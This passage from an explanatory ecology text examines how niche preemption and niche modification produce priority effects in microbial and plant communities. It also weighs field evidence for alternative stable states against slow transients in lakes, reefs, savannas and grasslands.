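When the split between strains changes but the total number of nodules does not, the cause looks like preemption of space. A root has a limited number of places to infect, and whichever strain arrives first takes more of them. But legumes also make fewer new nodules once they have enough nitrogen, a response known as autoregulation. Strain 1022 could therefore have kept T173 out by changing the state of the plant, which would be modification. Boyle and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms "are not easily distinguishable" in their experiment and that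 both may operate.

Nitrogen fertiliser could help to distinguish the two mechanisms. If the researchers fertilised plants that had no rhizobia and then added T173, the plants would have ample nitrogen but every place on the root would still be free. Poor nodulation by T173 would suggest that the plant's response to nitrogen keeps latecomers out, and normal nodulation would suggest that competition for places does.

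The result fits poorly with the prediction about function. The two strains are from the same genus and occupy the same organ, so they seem to belong to a single group, yet their order of arrival affected the plant's growth. An ecologist can keep the prediction by grouping strains according to whether they fix nitrogen. But that requires knowing what each strain does for the plant before grouping them, and the prediction then adds little to what the ecologist already knows.

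The difference in plant size may have arisen without either strain affecting the other, because plants that received 1022 first had its nitrogen two weeks earlier. In the statistical analysis, the first strain affected biomass, while the second had no detectable effect and did not alter the effect of the first. The nodules are better evidence of competition between the strains, but plants that received no bacteria also formed a few pink nodules, from rhizobia in the field soil. Some of the pink nodules on plants that received T173 first may also have come from soil rhizobia.

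### Putting the resource back

If latecomers fail because a resource has run low, restoring it should let them grow. Grainger and colleagues tried this with their nectar yeasts, for which amino acids are the main limiting nutrient. Each well of their plates held 9 microlitres of artificial nectar, and once a day they replaced 2 microlitres with fresh nectar. This kept the amino acids from running out completely, but if the residents had used them all, a replacement would have restored only about 22 percent of the starting concentration. Replacing nectar also dilutes any waste by the same fraction, so either change could explain any benefit to the latecomer.

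Grainger and colleagues therefore ran a supplementary experiment with added amino acids at high concentration. The extra amino acids reversed few of the 13 cases of mutual non-invasibility from the main experiment. The team concluded that depletion alone did not cause the exclusion.

They also point out that the resident populations were stable or still growing when the latecomers entered. This counts against complete exhaustion of the food but not against preemption in general, because a resident that has drawn a resource down to its R* also has a stable population.

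The obvious kinds of modification did not fit either, because the yeasts barely changed the nectar's acidity or sugar content. Grainger and colleagues suggest three remaining explanations: the strains may differ in which of the 22 amino acids they use and need, or, as some yeasts do, they may release toxins that harm competitors or secrete enzymes that break down sucrose and so feed their own kind. Depleting particular amino acids would be preemption, while releasing toxins would be modification, so even the broad type of mechanism is still unknown. If the supplement contained all 22 amino acids, it should have relieved a shortage of any one of them, which would weaken the amino acid explanation.

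A failed rescue is weak evidence against preemption when the residents are numerous. Suppose 10,000 resident cells and 10 newcomers share a well, and a researcher adds enough food for about 10,000 new cells. If all the cells feed at the same rate, both populations double and use up the food, leaving only 20 newcomers. If the newcomers then decline for a day and a half before anyone counts them, the added food will seem to have done nothing. A stronger test would hold the resource at a high level throughout, for instance with a continuous flow of fresh medium, and keep the waste at its original concentration.

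A successful rescue can also mislead. In the earlier example of two species sharing one nutrient, species A released a waste product that raised B's losses from 0.5 to 0.7 per day. The table gives B's daily growth rate as a latecomer at the resource level A leaves (2) and after a researcher raises that level to 10.

| Resource level | With A's waste | Without A's waste |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.03 | +0.17 |
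| 10 | +0.21 | +0.41 |

B declines only where food is low and the waste is present, so either adding food or removing the waste lets it invade. A researcher who only added food would conclude that preemption alone had kept B out, although B can invade at the low food level once the waste is gone. Preemption and modification jointly caused the exclusion, and only an experiment that tests all four combinations of food and waste levels would reveal this.

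In field experiments, as with *Chromolaena*, a researcher also has to check that fertiliser helps late plants more than it helps others.

### Where priority effects are strongest

The environment in which arrival order matters most does not necessarily reveal the mechanism. Grainger and colleagues tested yeasts in nectar at three levels of acidity and two of sugar, and found mutual exclusion more often with 40 percent sugar than with 20 percent. The early arriver was probably not excluding the latecomer by changing the sugar, however, because the yeasts had hardly altered it.

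The explanation lies in how evenly matched the strains were. Grainger and colleagues measured each strain's sensitivity to competition as

S = (growth rate alone − growth rate when invading)/growth rate alone.

A strain that grows at 2 per day alone and declines at 0.2 per day among residents has a sensitivity of (2 + 0.2)/2, or 1.1. A strain with a value above 1 cannot invade. Suppose two strains have sensitivities of 1.8 and 0.9 in nectar with little sugar. The second can invade the first, and it wins whatever the strains' starting numbers. If more sugar brings the values to 1.35 and 1.2, neither can invade the other. The product of the two sensitivities is 1.62 in both cases, so the added sugar narrows the gap between the sensitivities without changing the average strength of competition.

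On average, high sugar reduced the fitness differences between strains and had no clear effect on the destabilising part of the competition, while lower acidity reduced both. Lower acidity therefore made the strains more nearly equivalent without changing how often mutual exclusion occurred. An environmental factor can thus strengthen a priority effect that works through a different mechanism.

### Imitating the changed condition

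The most direct test of a suspected modification is to make the same change without the organism. Chappell and colleagues suspected that the bacterium *Acinetobacter nectaris* suppresses the yeast *Metschnikowia reukaufii* by acidifying nectar. In their tubes, pH was lower where the bacteria were denser. But denser bacteria also consume more nutrients, so this correlation could not show whether acid or a lack of nutrients suppressed the yeast.

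The researchers then lowered the pH of fresh nectar to 3 with hydrochloric acid. No bacteria had fed on it, so its amino acids were intact. Yeast grew poorly in this nectar when it started at low density, but not when it started at high density. Acid alone is therefore enough to hold back a small population, and latecomers usually arrive in small numbers.

In a second experiment, the researchers let yeast adapt by moving it into fresh nectar three times a week for 60 days, about the length of a flowering season. Four lineages lived in normal nectar at pH 6, four in nectar acidified to pH 3 with hydrochloric acid, and four in nectar in which *Acinetobacter* had grown for five days before the researchers filtered it out. The filtered nectar also had a pH of about 3, but it retained the other changes the bacteria had made.

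To compare the lineages, Chappell and colleagues grew each one with bacteria and alone, at a starting density of 10 or 10,000 cells per microlitre. The densities stood in for late and early arrival. The strength of the priority effect was

log(late yeast with bacteria/late yeast alone) − log(early yeast with bacteria/early yeast alone).

Suppose late yeast reaches 100 cells with bacteria and 10,000 alone, while early yeast reaches 5,000 with bacteria and 10,000 alone. Dividing each count with bacteria by the count without them removes the disadvantage of starting small. In base-10 logarithms, the ratios are −2 for late yeast and −0.3 for early yeast, so the result is −2 − (−0.3), or −1.7.

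Bacteria suppressed the yeast lineages from both kinds of acid nectar less than they suppressed the ancestral yeast or the lineages from normal nectar. The lineages from the nectar with hydrochloric acid are the most informative, because they became better at resisting bacteria without ever encountering anything that bacteria make or lacking anything that bacteria consume. This is good evidence that acid plays a part in the suppression, since tolerating acid would not otherwise have helped them. It is not conclusive, because there were only four lineages per treatment and yeast that copes with acid may also cope better with other kinds of stress.

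None of the three nectars showed whether acid is necessary as well as sufficient. To find out, the researchers would have had to bring the filtered nectar back to pH 6 and see whether sparse yeast recovered. If it still grew poorly, the bacteria must also have been starving it or poisoning it in some other way. Ratzke and Gore's buffer experiments came closer to this test, because they prevented the change in pH while the bacteria were still present. Food may matter in nectar too, since several of the repeated genetic changes in the acid-adapted yeasts lay near genes for making amino acids.

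Acid also cannot explain the opposite case, in which early yeast suppresses late bacteria. Lowering the pH did not affect *Acinetobacter* growth, and tubes with denser yeast had slightly higher pH. Chappell and colleagues think that early yeast uses up the amino acids. If so, this pair combines modification in one direction with preemption in the other, just as species A kept B out with its waste while B kept A out by consuming resources. The mechanism at work between two species may therefore depend on which arrives first.

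### Acid nectar in the field

Field surveys show that the acidification seen in the laboratory also occurs in real flowers, and at the expected strength. Chappell and colleagues measured the pH of nectar from 576 sticky monkeyflowers at two sites and found that the values clustered around 7.8, 5.5 and 2.6. These are close to the averages from an earlier experiment on nectar from newly opened flowers, which were about 7.5 without microbes, 5.5 with yeast and 2.5 with a different acid-producing bacterium. At another site, flowers with more bacteria tended to have more acidic nectar. The surveys do not establish that acidity keeps yeast out of real flowers, because the researchers did not change the pH of any living flower and follow the microbes.

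The acid also affects hummingbirds, which is relevant to Fukami's prediction about function. The team attached tubes of artificial nectar to garden stakes and measured how much animals drank in a day, allowing for evaporation. Video showed that most visitors were hummingbirds. When the nectar was rich in amino acids, they drank less of it at pH 2 than at pH 7. Stanford University's *Functional consequences*, a summary of Fukami's research, links microbial changes in nectar chemistry to pollinator attraction and seed production.

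Bacteria and yeasts are different groups under almost any classification, and early bacteria affect yeast by changing a condition, the nectar's acidity, so this case fits the prediction that modification alters function. The size of the effect in real flowers is less certain. The pH 2 nectar was more acidic than the nectar in a typical flower full of bacteria. In other years, when the researchers used nectar at pH 3.2 and also varied the sugar, they found no effect of acidity on how much the birds drank.

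### Growing latecomers in used medium

Another approach is to grow the latecomer in medium that the residents have already used, as in the earlier tests on gut bacteria. Dooley, Henry and Bergelson (2024), in *Impact of timing on the invasion of synthetic bacterial communities*, assembled 15 communities from 48 strains of leaf bacteria and grew them in broth made from thale cress leaves. Every day they moved one-hundredth of each culture into fresh broth. They introduced one of three invaders at the start, after 24 hours or after seven days, and followed the cultures for another week.

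About 24 percent of the introductions succeeded, meaning the invader was still present at the end. *Xanthomonas campestris* succeeded in 39 percent, *Pseudomonas poae* in 27 percent and *Pseudomonas viridiflava* in 6 percent. The researchers also took broth from uninvaded communities after one day and after seven days, filtered out the cells and grew each invader alone in the filtered broth.

*P. poae* was more likely to invade when it grew better in used broth. An increase of 0.1 in optical density, a measure of how cloudy the culture becomes as cells multiply, was associated with a rise of about 40 percent in the probability of invading. Preemption would produce this pattern, because a community that leaves less food should be harder to invade. The other two species hardly grew in any of the used broths, so the test could not explain why *X. campestris* invaded more often than *P. poae*.

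The timing of the introductions may be one reason. The researchers added the early and late invaders just after moving the residents into fresh broth, so the invaders entered a medium that was about 99 percent new. Used broth is what remains at the end of the daily cycle, when the residents have finished feeding. *X. campestris* may have lived on a share of each day's fresh food, which a test of leftovers would miss. It usually remained scarce, averaging about 3 percent of the community.

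Dooley and colleagues added mineral salts to every sample of used broth so that a shortage of minerals would not limit growth, but they did not restore the carbon. Good growth shows that usable carbon was left and that the residents' waste did not prevent its use. Poor growth could mean that the carbon had run out or that something in the broth was toxic. A researcher can distinguish these by restoring all the nutrients and trying again. If the latecomer now grows as well as in fresh medium, it had been starving, and if it still grows poorly, the residents have made the medium harmful. As with species B, though, abundant food can mask a moderately harmful waste product, so the researcher should restore nutrients only to the level the latecomer would have found without residents.

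The test also misses any effect that requires living residents. They may occupy surfaces, attack on contact or release a toxin that breaks down within hours. They also keep consuming nutrients, so a broth that supports an invader alone may not support it when residents outnumber it a thousand to one.

Dooley and colleagues found that resource use explained only part of the effect of timing. *P. poae* succeeded more often than expected when introduced after 24 hours and less often when introduced at the start. Across the invaders, introductions after 24 hours also changed community membership more than introductions at the start. When the researchers accounted for how well each invader grew in used broth, the estimated difference between introductions after one day and after seven shrank.

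The researchers hypothesize that a new community resists invasion because it still contains many species, one of which may compete strongly with the invader, while an old community resists because the surviving species use the food more fully. A one-day-old community has already lost many of its species (one went from 48 strains to about 13 in a day) but has not yet increased its use of resources. The researchers' analysis of species number did not account for the effect of timing.

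Some invaders changed the community lastingly even though they later disappeared. Half of these failed invasions coincided with the loss of at least one resident. A chemical trace probably doesn't explain a difference that persists over several transfers, because each transfer dilutes anything left in the broth a hundredfold, leaving only a millionth after three. More likely, the invader shifted the balance among the residents while it was there, and the new mix of species then sustained itself.

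### Removing the closest competitor

If preemption acts mainly between species with similar needs, taking away the resident most like the latecomer should remove most of the obstacle. Prasad, Santos-Matos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Priority effects drive strain-level community composition of honeybee gut microbiota*. They raised honeybees without their usual gut bacteria and fed them a community of 12 bacterial species. Three days later they fed them a second community of the same 12 species, with a different strain of most species. They examined the guts on the tenth day.

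Whichever community arrived first dominated. Of 19 strains, 17 colonised significantly fewer bees when they came late. The total abundance of a species was about the same whether the bees had received one strain of it or two. The gut therefore seems to have limited room for each species, and latecomers competed for that room instead of filling an unused part of the gut.

The researchers then repeated the experiment without one strain in the first community. They did this for both strains of three species, so each of six latecomers arrived in a gut that lacked its own species but contained the other 11. They measured recovery as

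(D − L)/(F − L),

where F is the latecomer's median abundance when it comes first, L is its abundance when it comes late to the full community, and D is its abundance when it comes late and its closest competitor is missing. If F is 100 million, L is 1 million and D is 20 million, recovery is 19/99, or about 19 percent. Full recovery would mean that the missing strain had been the whole obstacle.

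Recovery was far from full, so the missing strain was only part of the obstacle. Prasad and colleagues report recovery of 1 to 50 percent in their results, and 8 to 34 percent for at least four of the six strains in their discussion. One strain of *Lactobacillus apis* did not improve, and the data for one *Bifidobacterium* strain were too sparse to calculate a value.

When the missing strain was a *Bifidobacterium*, several other *Bifidobacterium* species in the second community also colonised better. Prasad and colleagues conclude that closely related species share much of their niche and that preemption acts among all of them. This would also explain the partial recovery, because the remaining relatives could have taken over much of the space and food that the missing strain would have used in the three days before the second feeding.

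The experiment provides good evidence about which residents matter, but less about how they act. Removing a strain stops it from both consuming nutrients and producing waste. If each *Bifidobacterium* produced a substance that harmed its relatives, removing one would also lead to a partial recovery that extended to other species of the genus. Prasad and colleagues measured neither nutrients nor waste products in the guts, so their case for preemption rests on the assumption that close relatives need the same resources. They propose measuring what each strain can metabolise and using fluorescent labels to see where in the gut it lives.

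Strains of one species form about as narrow a group as competitors can, so by Fukami's prediction, preemption among them should leave function unchanged. But strains of the same bee-gut species can carry quite different genes, including genes for breaking down carbohydrates. The researchers did not measure effects on the bees, so their experiment does not show whether arrival order changed only which strains were present or also what the community did for its host.

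### Overlap, impact and requirement

Relatedness is a convenient but rough proxy for similarity of needs. In the leaf communities that Dooley and colleagues studied, invaders did somewhat better where the residents were more distantly related to them. Yet *P. poae* succeeded less often when one close relative was present and more often when another was.

Vannette and Fukami (2013), in *Historical contingency in species interactions*, proposed to measure the relevant properties directly. They divided the niche into three components, adding overlap in resource use to the familiar impact and requirement, and made a prediction from each:

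- Priority effects are stronger between species whose use of resources overlaps more.
- Early arrivers that change their environment more exert stronger priority effects.
- Latecomers whose growth is more sensitive to such changes suffer more from them.

High overlap suggests preemption, because overlap concerns shared resources. Impact and sensitivity apply to both mechanisms, and researchers can use them to compare the two if they measure each resource and condition separately. In the earlier single-resource model, one species' effect on another was its impact multiplied by the other's sensitivity. With several factors, researchers can add up these products as a first approximation.

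Suppose an early arriver has an impact of 2 on amino acids and 1 on acidity, and a latecomer's sensitivities to those changes are 0.2 and 0.5. The total effect is 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.9, with 0.4 from preemption and 0.5 from modification. The change in acidity does more harm even though the early arriver changes the amino acids more. A latecomer that tolerated acid would suffer only the 0.4. Adding the effects this way doesn't work when two changes together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, or when a latecomer needs a minimum density to survive.

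Vannette and Fukami tested their predictions on nectar microbes and reported that niches were twice as predictive when they separated two components, what a species needs and what it does to its environment. Stanford University's *Niche-based predictions* instead says that the separated components predicted the strength of priority effects twice as well as relatedness did. On either account, measuring the two components separately improved the predictions. The evidence comes from a small group of microbes in one simple habitat, where a researcher can measure most of the chemistry that matters in a few drops of liquid. A meadow or a rocky shore would have many more factors to measure, and a researcher who missed a toxin could attribute its effect to a nutrient that happened to fall at the same time.

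## Field evidence for stable states and for slow transients

One lake can be clear while its neighbour is murky, and one reef can carry mostly coral while its neighbour carries mostly seaweed. The neighbouring sites may be in alternative stable states. But they may also differ in some way that nobody has measured, or one of them may be recovering from a disturbance too slowly for anyone to notice.

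### What would prove alternative stable states

To demonstrate alternative stable states, a researcher has to start different communities in the same environment and show that they remain different after the original occupants have died and been replaced. The difference must not depend on a continuing outside influence, such as hunting or fertiliser.

To test further for hysteresis, a researcher must change the environment, change it back and see whether the community returns by a different path. For example, a lake might turn murky when phosphorus rises above 100 micrograms per litre, but clear again only when phosphorus falls below 50. At 75 micrograms the lake could be in either state, depending on its history. Ten tanks held at ten fixed phosphorus levels could not reveal this, because the level has to rise and fall in the same tank, and do so slowly. If phosphorus falls to 40 micrograms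 in a month and the algae need a year to respond, murky water at the end of the month is evidence only of a delay.

Beisner (2003) describes two traditions of thinking about such shifts. In one, a disturbance changes the populations while the environment stays constant, and in the other, the environment itself changes. Both require the same kind of experimental evidence.

The requirement that alternative states occur in the same environment needs care when organisms alter their surroundings, as Peterson's ghost shrimp do. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, accept such cases only if a separate experiment shows that the organisms caused the physical difference.

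One way to judge persistence is to divide the time a community was left alone by the lifespan of its longest-lived species. Nine years of observation in a grassland whose plants live for 30 years gives 0.3, well short of the minimum of 1. The lifespans are often rough estimates, and even in a long study, a slow recovery can look like a permanent change. In an arid region where shrubs had replaced grass under cattle grazing, an area fenced for 20 years was still shrubland, while another fenced for 39 years had returned to grass. These were separate areas, so other differences between them may have contributed to the contrast.

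Researchers who cannot experiment look for indirect signs of alternative stable states, such as an abrupt change over time, a sharp boundary between communities, or a shortage of sites in intermediate states. Other processes can produce all of these signs. For example, ecologists often cited some abrupt changes in the North Pacific as shifts between states, but in longer records these changes look like part of a regular long cycle. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) concluded that field observations can provide hints of such states but need the support of experiments and models.

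### Sutherland's tiles

In the early 1970s, John Sutherland hung tiles under the dock of Duke University's marine laboratory in North Carolina to study how communities of attached animals develop. Sutherland (1989) recalls in *Historical Events Can Influence Community Structure* that tiles submerged in successive months developed entirely different communities, as did tiles submerged in the same month of different years. Larvae settled in abundance on new tiles but not on older tiles nearby, where adults of other species already covered the surface.

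Sutherland had expected an orderly succession. His colleague Steve Hubbell suggested that he was looking at alternative steady states and gave him a 1969 paper by Richard Lewontin, who asked whether one habitat could support more than one stable community. In his own 1974 paper, Sutherland called multiple stable points "an undeniable reality".

Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa disputed this in 1983, along with most of the other examples known at the time. Knowlton (2004), in *Multiple "stable" states and the conservation of marine ecosystems*, lists their three objections: some studies compared places with different physical conditions, others were too short to show that the communities were stable, and in the rest the difference lasted only as long as people kept disturbing the site. For example, where people hunt the sea otters that eat sea urchins, the urchins can strip the seabed of kelp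 and keep it bare, but the bare state may depend on the hunting.

The tile communities failed the test of persistence because the differences between them lasted only one generation. Adults preempted space by covering the surface, which kept larvae out, but they could not keep that space for their own species after they died. Whatever larvae were in the water then settled there. Paige and colleagues report that Sutherland could not replicate his results, and Schröder and colleagues, who drew on eight years of his observations, count the experiment as evidence against alternative stable states.

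Sutherland later described such communities as "only conditionally stable", meaning that they withstand some disturbances but not others. That is true of any alternative stable state, but the communities on the tiles still do not qualify as stable states, because the residents' natural deaths were enough to end each one. The experiment does demonstrate a strong priority effect that lasts about as long as the first occupants live.

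### Shallow lakes

A shallow lake can be clear, with dense underwater plants, or murky with algae and suspended mud. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how each state sustains itself. Plants hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. In murky water, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow. Waves and foraging fish then stir up the bare mud, and the fish eat the unsheltered animals that would otherwise control the algae.

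These feedbacks combine niche preemption and niche modification. Algae preempt light by intercepting it, and plants preempt nutrients by taking them up. Plants also modify the habitat by stabilising mud and providing shelter. When plants are lost, light declines partly because suspended mud blocks it, and this counts as modification because mud does not use light.

The most direct test is to remove most of the fish and see whether the lake stays clear. Meijer and colleagues (1999), cited by Schröder and colleagues, followed several small lakes for four to eight years after such removals. The murky state returned completely in some lakes and partly in others, and even the lake that stayed clear longest eventually turned murky again. In a separate experiment in tanks of about 3,000 litres, the underwater plant *Vallisneria americana* recovered after researchers removed it, and the competing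 community of floating ferns and algae did not take over permanently.

These results are evidence against alternative stable states in the lakes and tanks studied, but not in all shallow water. In the example with thresholds of 50 and 100 micrograms of phosphorus, a lake at 120 micrograms would become murky again after any fish removal, because only the murky state is stable there. The same removal at 75 micrograms could clear the lake permanently. A single failed removal cannot show whether a lake has no alternative state at any nutrient level or is outside the range where both states are possible.

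The main evidence in favour of stable states comes from lakes whose nutrient supply people have reduced. Paige and colleagues cite work in which lakes recovered along a different path from the one they took into the murky state, as hysteresis predicts. This evidence is weaker where researchers measured only the nutrients flowing in. Phosphorus stored in the mud can keep leaking into the water for years, so a lake may stay murky because its actual supply has not yet fallen.

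Other researchers attribute the shifts to outside disturbances or slow transients. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, examined chlorophyll-a, the green pigment ecologists use to estimate the amount of algae in water. If shallow lakes had two stable states, their chlorophyll values should tend to form a low cluster and a high one. The researchers concluded that neither such clustering nor alternative equilibria helped to explain the long-term patterns. Chlorophyll tracks only the algae, not the underwater plants on the other side of the feedback. But a lake that switched between clear and murky states should show a large change in algae, so the result is hard to reconcile with the theory.

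In shallow lakes, the evidence for the individual feedbacks is therefore stronger than the evidence that the states are permanent. If a lake stays clear for several years after people remove the fish, its plants have certainly affected it, even if it then turns murky again.

### Coral reefs

Coral reefs have two proposed stable states, one dominated by coral and the other by large seaweeds. Fish and sea urchins that graze on seaweed affect which one develops.

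Suppose a reef has 1,000 square metres of surface and the grazers can keep 500 cropped. If coral covers 600 square metres, the grazers can crop the remaining 400, and young coral can settle there. If a storm reduces the coral to 200 square metres, 800 are open to seaweed and 300 of those escape grazing. Seaweed in the ungrazed area can grow large, kill neighbouring coral and take up space where coral larvae would settle. Coral protects itself by occupying space, which is preemption, and by concentrating grazing on the remaining surface, which changes the conditions for seaweed.

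The largest natural test began in the Caribbean in the early 1980s, when disease killed most of the long-spined sea urchins (*Diadema antillarum*), typically more than 95 percent. Seaweed then spread over many reefs. Each urchin can release a million eggs a month, and the disease largely did not return, yet the urchins showed little sign of recovery for about two decades.

Knowlton suggests this may reflect a strong Allee effect. Urchins shed eggs and sperm into the water, and where males and females are far apart, few eggs are fertilised. The seaweed that spread after the die-off may also have prevented young urchins from settling, which would have let still more seaweed grow.

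But a steady recovery could look much the same for a long time. If a population falls to 5 percent of its former size and then grows by 10 percent a year, it reaches only 13 percent after ten years and needs more than 30 years to recover fully. Surveys whose counts vary from year to year could easily miss the early growth. By 2001 researchers were reporting local recoveries, which fit either a slow return or a lucky year that carried some populations over a threshold. Knowlton doubts that ecologists will ever have the data to tell these apart. The feedback between urchins and seaweed could operate in both cases, preventing recovery or only delaying it.

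Seaweed can also take over where grazers are plentiful. After a ship ran aground on the Great Barrier Reef, an unpalatable seaweed occupied the damaged area for a long time. Grazing fish avoid some seaweeds once the plants are large, so damage over a wide enough area can let seaweed grow too large for fish to eat it. Here too, the feedback might only slow the coral's return, as Bruce Hatcher, the ecologist who described the case, acknowledged.

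Peter Mumby and colleagues built a simple model in which grazing produced two stable states. Critics replied that reefs around the world had not shown the predicted switch to seaweed, and they questioned describing the change with a hysteresis curve. In response, Mumby and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to experiment on a slow-changing system with complex disturbances. That difficulty reasonably explains why the two stable states remain unproven in the field. Many corals live too long for researchers to follow them over several generations, and storms often interrupt recovery before a reef can settle into either state.

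The distinction between stable states and slow transients may matter less to reef managers than it does in theory. Knowlton argues that a feedback that delays recovery for decades can matter as much for conservation as one that prevents it indefinitely.

### Tropical savanna and forest

Open savanna and closed forest both occur in parts of the tropics with intermediate rainfall. The usual explanation is the fire feedback described earlier, in which grass fires hold back young trees and a closed canopy shades out the grass. This feedback involves both niche preemption, because the canopy takes the light, and niche modification, because the fires change conditions.

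The best-known evidence comes from satellite measurements of tree cover, which in regions of intermediate rainfall is mostly either low or high. Ecologists cannot watch one patch for the centuries it might take to switch states, so they compare many patches at a single time instead. Paige and colleagues point out that this works only if the patches share the same environment, include both states and have each had time to approach one of them.

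A hidden difference in the environment can also produce two groups. Suppose soil quality varies evenly from 0 to 10 across a region. Tree cover is 20 percent where quality is below 4, 80 percent where it is above 6, and rises steadily in between. Then 40 percent of patches have low cover, 40 percent have high cover, and only 20 percent fall between them, even though each patch's soil allows only one level of tree cover. Critics of the fire hypothesis argue that such differences may explain the satellite data.

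Supporters have replied that the method may underestimate how much land could support both states, because vegetation can also affect climate. For example, two sites might each receive 1,500 millimetres of rain a year under savanna, but if one became forest, it might gain another 200 millimetres. A researcher who compares only sites with equal rainfall would leave out this pair, and might conclude that the forest exists because its site is wetter. Peterson's point about ghost shrimp applies at this larger scale too, since the vegetation may have caused the difference in conditions.

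Researchers could help decide between the explanations by keeping fire out of a savanna until trees closed the canopy, then letting the surrounding fires return. If the forest survived for more than one generation of trees, fire history would have determined the state. If it reverted to savanna, either the forest was not stable there or the protected area was too small to resist fires at its edges. A full test would take many decades because trees live so long.

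### Removing plant groups from a young grassland

Ecologists can manipulate grassland on a much smaller scale. Helsen, Hermy and Honnay (2016), in *A test of priority effect persistence in semi-natural grasslands*, worked at four sites on the French–Belgian border. Managers had cleared the sites of trees and shrubs in 2007 and left the bare soil for plants to colonise naturally. A flock of sheep grazed the sites each year and carried in seeds.

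Three years into this process, in July 2010, the researchers marked out 48 plots of 5 by 5 metres. They used small, targeted doses of weedkiller to remove all the grasses, sedges and rushes from 16 plots and all the legumes from another 16, and left the other 16 untreated. They recorded every plant species and its cover just before the treatment and in each of the next three summers.

The team expected grasses to hold back similar plants mainly by preemption, so that removing the grasses would let those plants in. They expected legumes to affect other kinds of plants by adding nitrogen to the soil. They also thought that the plants that filled the gaps would have their own priority effects and keep the treated plots different.

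The first two expectations received modest support. Plots without grasses had an estimated 8.9 species of large, competitive herbs, compared with 8.2 in untouched plots and 7.7 in plots without legumes. These counts exclude the grasses and legumes themselves. Plots without legumes also had slightly more tree and shrub species. Because legumes and large herbs mostly belong to different groups, Helsen and colleagues attribute the effect of legumes to changes in soil nitrogen. But they did not measure soil nitrogen, and they give conflicting accounts of whether it rose or fell.

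The third expectation was wrong. By 2013, grasses and legumes had largely recovered in the plots from which the researchers had removed them, and total plant cover no longer differed clearly between treatments. The returning plants mostly belonged to the original species. An index of how far grass-like species had replaced one another between 2010 and 2013 was 0.39 in plots where the researchers had killed these plants and 0.41 in plots where they had not.

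Helsen and colleagues suggest that the removed plants had changed the soil in a lasting way that helped their own species return or kept others out. This would be a priority effect that outlived the plants themselves. A simpler explanation is that the same species spread in from just outside each plot. Every point in a plot was within 2.5 metres of an edge, and many of the grasses spread by runners or underground stems. The researchers also left the dead roots in the ground. They acknowledge these problems and conclude that soil effects were probably weaker than the return of the same species would suggest.

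The experiment shows recovery after a disturbance, but it does not show whether an alternative state was possible, because the team did not sow a different community in the gaps to see whether it could persist. When resident species are removed from a plot in the middle of a meadow, they have a good chance of being the first to arrive again.

Other grassland experiments have found differences that faded. Helsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Plückers and colleagues in which plots sown with different mixtures became very similar within four years, and a study of seasonal pools in which priority effects disappeared after seven years. In these cases, arrival history produced alternative transient states.

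### How many direct tests have succeeded

Schröder and colleagues searched the literature up to 2004 for experiments that could test for alternative stable states, and found 35. They rejected 14, mostly because the experiments were too short. Thirteen of the other 21 found alternative stable states and eight did not.

| Setting | States found | States not found | Unsuitable test |
|---|---|---|---|
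| Laboratory | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Field, including outdoor tanks | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Laboratory tests found alternative stable states much more often than field tests did. This may be partly because laboratory researchers mostly used plankton, insects and microbes, which complete many generations quickly. Constant laboratory conditions may also preserve states that storms, droughts and newcomers would disrupt outdoors. The sample is too small to separate these explanations. None of the three conclusive tests in the sea found alternative stable states.

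Only one of the 35 experiments, on baker's yeast in a culture vessel, conclusively tested for hysteresis by changing conditions in both directions. The researchers raised and lowered the flow rate of fresh medium, and the yeast did not switch back at the same flow rate where it had first switched.

Eleven of the experiments dealt with colonisation, and most varied the order or rate at which species arrived. They come closest to testing whether priority effects can be permanent. Three found alternative stable states, two did not, and six were unsuitable. All three positive results came from the laboratory, and Schröder and colleagues noted minor problems with each. In one, three species of algae formed different communities depending on arrival order, but the populations were still changing after 50 days. In another, communities of protozoans differed after 48 days, but the researchers had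 not checked whether the missing species could invade. In the third, with a moth, a parasitic wasp and a virus, communities diverged at random rather than according to arrival order.

The seven positive results that Schröder and colleagues consider unambiguous all came from experiments in which researchers disturbed an existing community or started all the species together. These results show that more than one state can persist under the same conditions, but not that arrival order alone would lead a natural community into one state or the other.

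The three successful field tests were all among these seven. In the first, researchers fenced geese out of patches of an Arctic salt marsh that heavy grazing had left bare, and the plants had still not returned after 13 years. A separate study had shown that losing plants makes the soil saltier, which hinders new plants. In the second, researchers excluded a predatory spider from plots in an abandoned field. After one year without spiders the plant community recovered, but after two or more years a tall goldenrod remained dominant. The third used outdoor tanks with snails and the insects that prey on them. Where large snails were common at the start, they stayed common because they were too big for the insects to eat.

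Environmental conditions also affect the outcome. In the snail experiment, starting numbers mattered only at intermediate nutrient levels. On the shores of the Gulf of Maine, one group found that mussels dominated where water flowed fast and the brown seaweed *Ascophyllum nodosum* where it flowed slowly, which suggests that the environment determines which species dominates. Another group, working in sheltered bays, found no obvious difference between mussel and seaweed sites and argued for alternative states. Knowlton suggests that both may be right, because the bays may have an intermediate flow in which either community can persist.

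A longer seaweed experiment began on a shore in 1974, too late for the early reviews to include its results. According to the University of Maine's *New paper on intertidal alternate states*, Bruce Menge and colleagues reported in 2017 that their experiment had induced a canopy of another brown seaweed, *Fucus*, which persisted for 38 years within a community dominated by *Ascophyllum*. *Fucus* plants usually live for only a few years, so the canopy must have replaced itself several times, which is far more than Sutherland's tiles could show. The researchers still phrased their title as a question ("Alternative state?"), and the shrubland that took more than 20 years to recover is another reason for caution.

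### Why niche modification dominates the field examples

Most well-known field examples involve niche modification. Paige and colleagues list seven types of ecosystem in which researchers have proposed alternative states, including lakes, reefs, savannas, drylands and mussel beds. The mechanisms include fire, water clarity, grazing and plants helping rain soak into dry soil. No entry involves only competitors using up a shared resource.

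One reason that field examples of stable states tend to involve modification is that, in theory, it can make two species exclude each other more readily than competition for resources can. But modification may also be easier to notice. If preemption mainly decides which of several similar species holds a site, as Fukami predicted, its effects will be hard to see, whereas a change from clear to murky water or from savanna to forest is easy to see. Knowlton argues that multiple stable states could be common in the sea and still go undetected if their conspicuous species differ little, because ordinary disturbance would hide the contrast. Ecologists who start from striking contrasts will tend to find modification even if preemption produces lasting states just as often.

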